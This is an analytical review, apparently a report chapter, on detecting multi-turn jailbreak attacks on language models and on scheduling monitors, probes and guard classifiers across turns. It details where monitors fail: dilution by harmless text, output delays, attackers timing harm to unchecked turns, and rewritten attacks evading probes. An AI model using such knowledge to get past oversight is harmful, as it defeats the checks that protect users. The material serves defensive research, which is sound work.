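A monitor that could recognise an attack from its first turns would not need to identify the exact turn that completes the harm. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, tested whether the course of a conversation predicts the outcome of an attack. The study ran 7,525 gradually escalating attacks of up to eight turns on four models, and 69.6% succeeded.

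Researchers converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its words or meaning, so a conversation becomes a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. If vᵢ is the point for message i and N is the number of messages, the path's length is L = |v₂ − v₁| + |v₃ − v₂| + … + |v_N − v_{N−1}| and the net distance is D = |v_N − v₁|. The ratio D/L measures how directly the conversation moved. Other features record the average step, when unusual values occur and how long a value keeps falling. A simple classifier used these features to predict whether the attack would succeed.

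At first, it ranked a successful attack above a failed one 99.1% of the time. Nearly all of this accuracy came from conversation length. Failed attacks always ran for eight turns, while successful ones stopped after an average of 3.3, and a longer conversation usually has a longer path.

To remove this clue, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut each to its first six. The ranking rate fell to 70% with six turns, and was 67% with five, 65% with four, 63% with three and 61% with two. Llama Guard 4's rate was 57% with six turns, 52% with five and 49% with four, which is about chance.

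Ozmen and Majumdar estimate that length accounted for 95% of the original separation. They convert each ranking rate A into a distance d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(A), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The distance is 3.35 for the original 99.1% and 0.74 for 70%, so length's share is 1 − 0.74²/3.35², or about 0.95. This estimate is rough because it assumes normally distributed features and compares two different sets of conversations.

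The six-turn requirement also removed most of the successful attacks but essentially none of the failures. The paper's percentages imply that about 640 of some 5,240 successes (12%) remained. The early-warning results therefore concern unusually slow successes. Typical successes ended before the sixth turn, and the study does not show whether their first two turns would have revealed them.

The study also includes no harmless conversations. Its classifier separates attacks that will work from attacks that will fail, rather than attackers from ordinary users. This makes the comparison with Llama Guard somewhat unfair, since a guard that correctly flagged every attack would score no better than chance here. A ranking rate of 61% after two turns might justify closer attention to a conversation already under suspicion, but the study gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary users.

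### A detector tested on real conversations

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) did include harmless conversations, and the result changed completely depending on which ones were used. The paper adapts GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe adds the reply "Sure" after a prompt and calculates the gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more probable. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe compares the direction of a new prompt's gradient with that of an average for known harmful prompts.

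For conversations, the researchers scored overlapping windows of one to seven user messages and kept the highest score. They also tried scoring all the user's messages at once. The detector never read the model's responses.

Using windows of three messages, one monitor ranked 537 human-written attacks above synthetic harmless conversations 98% of the time. This fell to 76% when the attacks were compared with 2,000 real conversations from WildChat. The threshold that worked best on the synthetic conversations flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the WildChat conversations.

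Some of those flags may have been correct, because the WildChat sample contained jailbreak templates and similar text. The synthetic conversations were also unusually easy to tell apart from attacks. They covered subjects such as cooking and travel, and most had only two turns, so length may have helped distinguish them, as it did in *PsychoPass*. But the researchers matched the WildChat conversations to the attacks by length.

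The next table shows how often the detector ranked an attack above a WildChat conversation. The last column covers 149 successful attacks in which another model escalated gradually.

| User messages scored together | Llama 3.1, attacks by people | Qwen2.5, attacks by people | Llama 3.1, automated escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 56% | 50% |
| Three | 76% | 57% | 31% |
| Seven | 74% | 55% | 30% |
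| All | 74% | 59% | 32% |

On Llama, more context made the detector worse at recognising attacks written by people. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. The Qwen results do not fit this explanation, since scoring the full history worked best there, although no setting worked well. Even the best setting on Llama caught only 50.8% of the attacks when it flagged 10% of the real conversations.

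The automated attacks ranked below ordinary conversations in most settings. Their messages were polite and formal, and the harmful text appeared in the responses, which the detector had no access to. This evidence is indirect, but it supports Shen and colleagues' argument for reading responses more strongly than their own GPT-5.2 comparison does.

Conversation length may also have lowered these rankings. The automated attacks averaged about three user messages, while 63% of the WildChat conversations had more than three. A longer conversation has more windows and so more chances of a high score. If the detector scored one message at a time and every message were equally likely to score highly, a three-message attack would outrank a six-message conversation only a third of the time. The number of windows cannot explain the 32% in the last row, where the detector gives each conversation a single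 score.

A detector calibrated on single prompts may also measure the wrong signal. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds that models' internal representations of harmfulness shift during a conversation and often differ from those for single prompts. These representations also become easier to separate as the conversation continues, so a suitable detector might improve with more turns. Sheta and colleagues saw no improvement when they built their reference direction from multi-turn attacks, but they tested it on only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations.

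### Reasoning about the conversation before responding

Instead of adding a separate monitor, developers can train the main model to assess the conversation itself. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B. Their method is unrelated to the streaming monitor of the same name by Garg and colleagues. Before each response, the model writes a structured assessment:

1. It lists any signs of manipulation, chosen from 11 types such as claims of authority and gradual escalation.
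2. It describes a harmless and a harmful interpretation of the user's intent and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It answers fully if the score is 1 or 2, gives a limited answer at 3 and refuses at 4 or 5.

The second step is meant to stop the model from settling on one interpretation and then finding reasons for it. The training data contained 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. The rewards favored caution, with a penalty of 0.4 for a risk score one point too low and 0.2 for a score one point too high. But refusing a request that deserved a full answer carried the same penalty as answering it with harmful content.

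Across seven attack methods, the average success rate was 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for the best other defence and 74.9% with no defence. Five of the seven methods had also supplied training conversations, though for different harmful requests. In tests of excessive refusal, the model failed to help with 6.7% of requests that only looked harmful. The original Llama model might have refused some of these too.

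That 6.7% is a share of single requests, while TurnGate's 16.6% is a share of whole conversations. If a model wrongly refused 6.7% of requests independently, about 19% (1 − 0.933³) of three-turn conversations made up of such requests would contain at least one wrong refusal. The two studies also used different test material, so they do not show which defence wrongly refuses users more often. The model also has to write its assessment before every response, which takes extra time.

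Unlike TurnGate, this method decides before the model responds. It can steer the response, but it doesn't check whether the finished response supplies the last piece needed for harm.

### Position biases in models that read

A conversation-level monitor can overlook part of a conversation even when the whole conversation is in its context. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave models numbered lists of unrelated sentences and asked which ones were harmful. To test the effect of position, they used 1,500-token inputs in which a quarter of the text was toxic, offensive or hateful. They put the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of the input and ran each arrangement 128 times.

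Llama 3 detected harmful sentences most often when they were in the first third and least often when they were in the last. The answer format may have contributed to this, because the model had to list the sentence numbers in ascending order. If it ended the list too soon, it would miss the last sentences most often.

The same study found that the models had more trouble identifying harmful sentences as the researchers added harmless ones around them. The models still estimated the proportion of harmful sentences fairly well, but they often picked the wrong ones. A monitor of this kind could therefore estimate roughly how much harm a long conversation contains but misidentify where it occurs.

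In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate texts of five passages, one of them hateful, and varied the position of the hateful passage. Llama 3 was most likely to produce a harmful translation when the hateful passage came third (80.0%), and Llama 2 when it came fourth (51.1%). Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo produced the fewest harmful translations when it came last.

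| | Ghorbanpour and Fraser | Chu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | List the harmful sentences | Translate the text |
| Text | About 50 unrelated sentences, a quarter harmful | Five passages of about 100 tokens, one harmful |
| What counts as a failure | Leaving out a harmful sentence | Translating the harmful passage |
| Where failures were most common | The last third, for Llama 3 | The middle, for models with stronger safeguards |

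In the translation task, models were not asked to look for harm. To produce a harmful result, a model had to both accept the task and translate the harmful passage, and a change that makes one more likely can make the other less likely. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had weaker safeguards, produced fewer harmful translations when the passage was in the middle because they tended to skip it.

Telling the models to look for harm made a large difference. When Chu and colleagues instructed them to do a safety check before translating, the share of harmful translations fell below 5% for five of the six models tested. The two studies therefore measure different abilities, and a bias found in one may not appear in the other. The translation result is better evidence of whether an assistant will notice harmful material without being told to look for it, while the sentence-listing task is closer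 to what a monitor does.

Neither study used conversations, so position in the text is a proxy here for position among the turns. In a finished transcript that a monitor reads once, early turns are at the beginning and late turns at the end. But if the monitor rereads the conversation after every turn, the newest response is always last. A monitor with the bias that Ghorbanpour and Fraser found would then be weakest on the newest response, which is the most important one to check.

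Dilution also affects specialised guards. Chu and colleagues placed the hateful text among three longer harmless news passages and had guards screen the input before it reached the model. With Llama Guard 3, GPT-5.2's rate of harmful translations rose from zero to 75.5%. When the guard checked the input in chunks of at most 300 words, the rate fell to 3.2%. Chunking helps when one passage is harmful by itself, but it could separate the parts of a harmful request spread over several turns.

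### How misses change the apparent location of harm

Researchers often use monitors and judges to measure where harm occurs, so a change in detection accuracy across turns can look like a change in how often harm occurs. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful at both the first turn and the tenth, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses at each. If it catches 90% of the harmful responses at the first turn, it flags 0.9 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 10.8% of all responses there. If it catches only 60% at the tenth turn, where the context is longer, it flags 7.8%, which makes the tenth turn look safer even though the risk is the same.

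False alarms can create the opposite impression. If the judge still catches 90% of the harmful responses at the tenth turn but wrongly flags 6% of the harmless ones, it flags 14.4% of all responses. Researchers can correct for both errors if they know the judge's rates at each turn. Rearranging the earlier formula for the measured rate, m, gives the true share:

α = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here TPR and FPR are again the judge's true and false positive rates. Using one average of each for all turns would not remove the bias. Chu and colleagues had a related problem in their position experiments. Changing the length or position of the harmful input also changed the responses, which made automatic labels unreliable, so two people labelled each response instead.

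Message-level judging also biases the results towards early turns because it is most likely to miss harm that builds up over several responses, which can only be complete in the second turn or later. In Shen and colleagues' data, Llama Guard detected almost none of the harmful conversations, even with the history included.

A monitor's records of blocked responses are misleading in a similar way. About half of TurnGate's blocks in harmful conversations came before the harm was complete, so counting blocks by turn would place the harm too early. Blocking also hides what would have happened in later turns, as attack studies do when they stop at the first success.

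## How to divide monitoring effort along a conversation

Deciding which turns to monitor means weighing turn risk against the number of conversations that get that far. If N conversations begin, the expected harm at turn t is

Hₜ = N × sₜ × rₜ × vₜ

Here sₜ is the share of conversations that reach turn t, rₜ is the turn risk, and vₜ is the average severity of a harmful response at that turn.

The value of checking a single response also depends on the monitor:

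Vₜ = rₜ × TPRₜ × mₜ × vₜ − (1 − rₜ) × FPRₜ × a − cₜ

TPRₜ and FPRₜ are the monitor's true and false positive rates at turn t, mₜ is the share of the harm that a flag can still prevent, a is the cost of a false alarm, and cₜ is the cost of running the check.

Suppose we count a harmful response as a loss of 100 units, a false alarm as a loss of 1, and a check as a loss of 0.01. Suppose also that the monitor catches 80% of harmful responses, wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and prevents all the harm whenever it flags correctly. At a turn risk of 1%, a check is worth 0.8 − 0.099 − 0.01, or about 0.69 units. At a turn risk of 0.1%, it is worth 0.08 − 0.1 − 0.01, or about −0.03, so the company would do better without it. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless responses, the check would be worth running at both levels of risk.

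### A worked example

In this invented service, half of the remaining conversations end after each turn. The risk of a harmful output at a given turn grows in proportion to the turn number, from 0.1% at turn 1 to 1% at turn 10. The table covers 100,000 conversations.

| Turn | Responses | Harmful responses | Harmful per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 100 | 2 |
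| 3 | 25,000 | 75 | 3 |
| 4 | 12,500 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 to 9 | 12,109 | 71 | 5.8 |
| 10 and later | 391 | 4 | 11 |
| All | 200,000 | 400 | 2 |

The first two turns account for half of all harmful responses, although a response at turn 10 is ten times as likely to be harmful as one at turn 1. Turns 10 and later make up 0.2% of all responses and 1.1% of the harmful ones, so a check there is about 5.5 times as likely to find a harmful response as a check on a randomly chosen response.

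Total harm and yield per check lead to different advice. Total harm is useful for deciding what to build, since a monitor designed only for turns 10 and later could prevent at most about four of the 400 harmful responses. Once a company has a monitor but can run it on only some responses, it can use yield per check to choose which ones. With 100,000 checks, the company could cover every first turn and find 100 harmful responses, or cover every later turn and find 300.

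Late checks can lose their advantage if they take more computing. A guard that rereads the whole conversation reads about ten times as much text at turn 10 as at turn 1. The computing needed would then grow as fast as the risk, and the guard would find the same number of harmful responses per unit of computing at every turn.

Severity affects both the total harm in each part of a conversation and the harm per response. If harmful responses became more severe, as well as more common, in proportion to the turn number, the first two turns would account for only 25% of the harm. Turns 10 and later would account for 4%, which is 20.5 times their share of the responses. If severity instead fell in inverse proportion to the turn number, every response would carry the same expected harm, and the first two turns would account for 75% of the total.

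The results also depend heavily on how quickly conversations end. In the example, only one conversation in about 17 million reaches turn 25, whereas Microsoft reported that about 1% of Bing conversations got roughly that far. If 20% of the remaining conversations ended after each turn instead of 50%, about 0.5% would reach turn 25. In that case, 10% of the harmful responses would occur in the first two turns and 38% at turn 10 or later. A company therefore needs its own data on conversation length to tell whether most of its harmful responses come early.

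### Choosing responses by their turn

The next table applies several policies to the original example, assuming that the monitor recognises every harmful response it checks.

| Policy | Checks | Harmful responses found | Found per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn only | 100,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| First two turns | 150,000 | 200 | 1.3 |
| Every third turn (3, 6, 9 and so on) | 28,571 | 98 | 3.4 |
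| Turn 5 and later | 12,500 | 75 | 6.0 |
| A random 20% of responses | 40,000 | 80 | 2.0 |
| 10% at turn 1, 20% at turn 2, and so on up to 100% | 39,961 | 119 | 3.0 |
| Every response | 200,000 | 400 | 2.0 |

Checking only the first turn is the least efficient policy here because it puts every check where the risk is lowest. It would work better if risk fell as the conversation went on, as it did in *ADVERSA*. Checking every third turn finds almost as many harmful responses with less than a third of the checks, but it misses the first two turns. Increasing scrutiny as the conversation lengthens finds about 50% more harmful responses than a random sample of the same size and leaves no turn entirely unchecked.

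Companies also have to choose which parts of a response to monitor. Streaming monitors flag many harmful responses in the first tenth of the text, so checking only the opening would catch a good share of them. But it would miss the lock example, where the harmful instructions begin halfway through.

A schedule can also depend on what the monitor has already seen. *Active Monitoring with RTLola* (2025) tested this in a drone simulator with limited bandwidth for reading sensors. A monitor that chose its next readings based on its current state detected violations early, using much less bandwidth than one that received every input at a fixed rate. The drone was not evading the monitor, so the comparison applies better to ordinary chatbot users than to attackers.

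For a chatbot, the text itself is usually the most useful guide to which responses to check. In the example, checking turn 5 and later covers 6.25% of responses but only 19% of the harmful ones. A lightweight first check that selected the same number of responses by their content would do better if it found more than 19% of the harmful ones. That is a low threshold, and several companies now use such a check.

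### Screening everything and escalating some of it

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on examples that another model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one guard for the prompt and another that scores the response after every token. A prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for normal use. A later version, which covered chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations (about 19 more refusals) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

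Sharma and colleagues also measured how much each guard contributed, using prompts from a programme that paid outsiders to attack the prototype. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only its safety training, 2% with the prompt guard added, and 0.5% with both guards. The value of a check depends on which other checks come before it. Because the prompt guard had already cut the success rate to 2%, the response guard lowered it by only 1.5 percentage points, but that was three quarters of what the prompt guard had missed.

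Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, changed the design in three steps. They first replaced the separate guards with one that reads the prompt and response together, because testers had exploited the separation. This increased computation by half. To reduce it, they put a smaller guard in front and sent only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. Finally, they replaced the smaller guard with a probe, a very small classifier that reads internal states the main model has already computed.

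In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Compute is measured relative to the older design.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompt and response | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
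| One guard reading both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, starting with a small guard | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A simple formula accounts for most of the last saving. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is

c = c₁ + e × c₂

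The small guard used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the large guard's compute is 1, the two stages together use 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, more than three quarters of it in the first stage. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates the added compute at about 1% if the system ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

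Escalation also makes the probe's false alarms less disruptive, because the second stage normally clears them without the user noticing. The system escalated 5.5% of traffic but refused only 0.05% of queries, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. The probe's threshold can therefore be low, and it has to be, because a harmful response that the probe misses never reaches the second stage.

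The evidence for lower running costs is stronger than the evidence for greater safety. If the newest and oldest systems had the same rate of serious vulnerabilities, the newest would have at most one of the 14 found across both by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between tests. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions in a subject, against the system with the small guard in front, but no tester found one against the probe-based system.

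The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the earlier figure came from a different set of rules and a sample of conversations. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is about a third. The 0.05% also includes any queries the system was right to refuse, so the false-alarm rate could be lower. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being refused, a 100-turn conversation would have about a 5% chance of at least one refusal.

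### When the probe should fire

A probe that screens a response as the model writes it has to raise the alarm at the right point, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Sharma and colleagues trained their response guard to predict the final label from every partial response. If half of the responses with a certain harmless opening later turn harmful, the guard learns to give that opening a 50% chance of harm. This training teaches the guard to forecast harm, which favours flags near the decision point.

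Cunningham and colleagues instead wanted the probe to call a harmless opening harmless, whatever came next. Their training method gives each position t the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / τ)

Here zₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, k runs over the positions in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1 and two positions scoring −4 and 2, the second gets 99.8% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for giving a harmless opening a low score, as long as it gives a high score once the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, any high score gets a large weight and a large penalty. The weighting therefore favours flags near the onset of harm.

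The second stage combines both kinds of evidence in a final score that gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the large guard. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's rankings agreed less with the large guard's than the small guard's did, so the probe and the large guard were less likely to miss the same attacks. Reading internal states may also become more important because visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for monitoring, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

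Two-stage systems differ in what they look for first. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's system first checks whether the conversation is about a sensitive subject, such as biology, and runs a second check that takes more compute only if it is.

### Probes on long inputs and several turns

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how well probes work on much longer text. They trained the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. They tested the probes on short requests, conversations that escalated over several turns, and inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens. In the long inputs, they surrounded the harmful request with ordinary computer code and placed it at the start, at the end or shortly before the end.

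The table compares two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to classify the input. Most of the harmless short and long inputs were coding requests, while the harmless conversations discussed security and resembled attacks.

| | Average of all tokens | Best ten-token window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
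| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Harmless short inputs flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long inputs flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The first probe fails on long inputs because it averages the scores of all tokens. Suppose 100 harmful tokens each score 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags an input if the average is above zero. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1, so the probe flags it. In an input of a million tokens, the average is about −1, so the probe misses the same harmful tokens. The second probe calculates a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere cannot lower the score.

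Taking the highest score risks false alarms, because a longer input offers more chances for one. One of the other probes, which scored inputs by their highest-scoring individual tokens, missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.1% of the harmless long inputs. Training on long inputs can also keep a probe from missing long attacks. A third kind of probe, which learned how much weight to give each token, missed 87.9% of the long attacks after training on short inputs and 1.3% after training on long ones as well. Adding the long inputs made training 22 times as expensive.

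Long inputs and many turns turned out to be separate problems. The ten-token probe handled nearly a million tokens well but missed about three times as large a share of multi-turn attacks as of short ones. The attacks also differed in content, so the number of turns may not be the only cause. If detection in the worked example fell from 91.4% to 73.8% at turn 10, a check there would find about 4.4 times as much as the average check, instead of 5.5 times. Checks at turn 10 would still be the most productive unless false alarms also became much more common. The evidence on false alarms in conversations is weak because the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 61.

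Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases and passes only uncertain ones to the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe never refuses a query by itself. Letting it do so saves money, but the language model then doesn't check the cases where the probe is confidently wrong.

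The overall error depends on the weight given to each kind of mistake. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate, because attacks are rare. If a share r of inputs is harmful, one missed attack then counts as much as (1 − r)/(10r) false alarms, which is about 100 when r is 0.1% and about 10 when r is 1%. In the worked example, with a fixed threshold chosen this way, a missed attack at turn 10 would count a tenth as much as one at turn 1.

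A company could correct for this by lowering the threshold as the conversation lengthens. If the probe's score estimates the log odds of harm and doesn't depend on the turn number, a rise in the risk of harm per turn from 0.1% to 1% justifies lowering the threshold by about 2.3. If the probe reads the whole conversation, its score may already reflect the length, and the adjustment would then count the same evidence twice. A lower threshold would also cause more false alarms in long, harmless conversations.

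### When attackers know the pattern

The calculation so far assumes that monitoring doesn't change which turns harm occurs in. But an attacker who knows that a company checks only the first two turns can wait for the third. Suppose an attacker can place a harmful request at turn 1 or turn 2, and the company can check one turn per conversation. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful responses it checks at turn 1 and 60% of those it checks at turn 2.

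| Chance of checking turn 1 | Chance of checking turn 2 | Caught at turn 1 | Caught at turn 2 | Caught if the attacker chooses the safer turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 36% | 36% | 36% |

The best policy makes both turns equally risky for the attacker, so it puts more checks where the monitor is weaker. The opposite applies to harm that stays at the same turn, because a lower detection rate makes a check less valuable. Ordinary users who drift into harmful conversations do not plan around checks, so turn risk remains the better guide for them. A service with both kinds of user needs some coverage of every turn, with extra checks where its own data show higher risk. Choosing the turns for some of those checks at random keeps an attacker from knowing which turn is safe.

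Attackers also adapt to parts of the defence other than the monitoring schedule. Sharma and colleagues found that their testers tended to target the weakest part of the system, which was the method for grading answers rather than the guards. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Their ten-token probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten to look natural, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%.

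This makes the detection rate in the formula less certain than it looks. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. A company that measured only the 0.2% figure might cut back on other checks, believing that this monitor almost never failed.

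Companies can also make searching for gaps more expensive. Anthropic charges users for some refusals that come before the model has written anything, including those from its biology guard, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A random check has a similar effect only if being caught has consequences. At the 36% detection rate above, an attacker who can start again without penalty has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful response through in three tries (1 − 0.36³).

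### Blocking first and reviewing later

A flag can prevent all the harm only if the system acts before the user sees the text. In Sharma and colleagues' testing programme, an error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the response guard had flagged harm. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the error. In the lock example, a monitor that flagged the response at token 130 would have been useless with a 128-token delay, because only 70 tokens remained.

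Blocking has to happen quickly and affects users immediately, so its false alarms do a lot of harm. A company can reduce that harm with a milder response than refusal. When a guard flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests redirected this way because misuse could be catastrophic. An August update cut the number of biology requests sent to Opus 5 by about 85%.

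Under the formula, very high severity can justify many false alarms, especially if each one inconveniences the user only slightly. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks when it released Fable 5.1. Because the model was more capable in that area, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin that still blocks some harmless uses.

Later review cannot take back instructions that a user has already read, but it can use the whole conversation, compare several conversations from one account, and take more time over each. It suits harm that builds up gradually through responses that each look harmless when written. It also makes random checks more useful. If each harmful conversation has a 36% chance of detection, someone who has ten of them has about a 99% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.64¹⁰). The company can then close the account, provided the person has not used a different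 one each time.

The choice between blocking outputs and reviewing them later depends on whether the harm is reversible. One response may be enough to provide a recipe for a weapon, so most of the effort there should go into blocking. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusion over weeks, a review after the first few days could still prevent most of the harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly separates reversible from irreversible threats, and blocking from later monitoring, when it covers the company's internal use of its models.

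Blocking cannot replace review, because some attacks will get through. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system that AISI had tested by December 2025 was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. But the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

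A company can use what it learns from a successful attack to improve its blocking. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls, Anthropic brought the model back with a new guard that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure applies to a known technique, so it does not show how well the guard would detect a new one.
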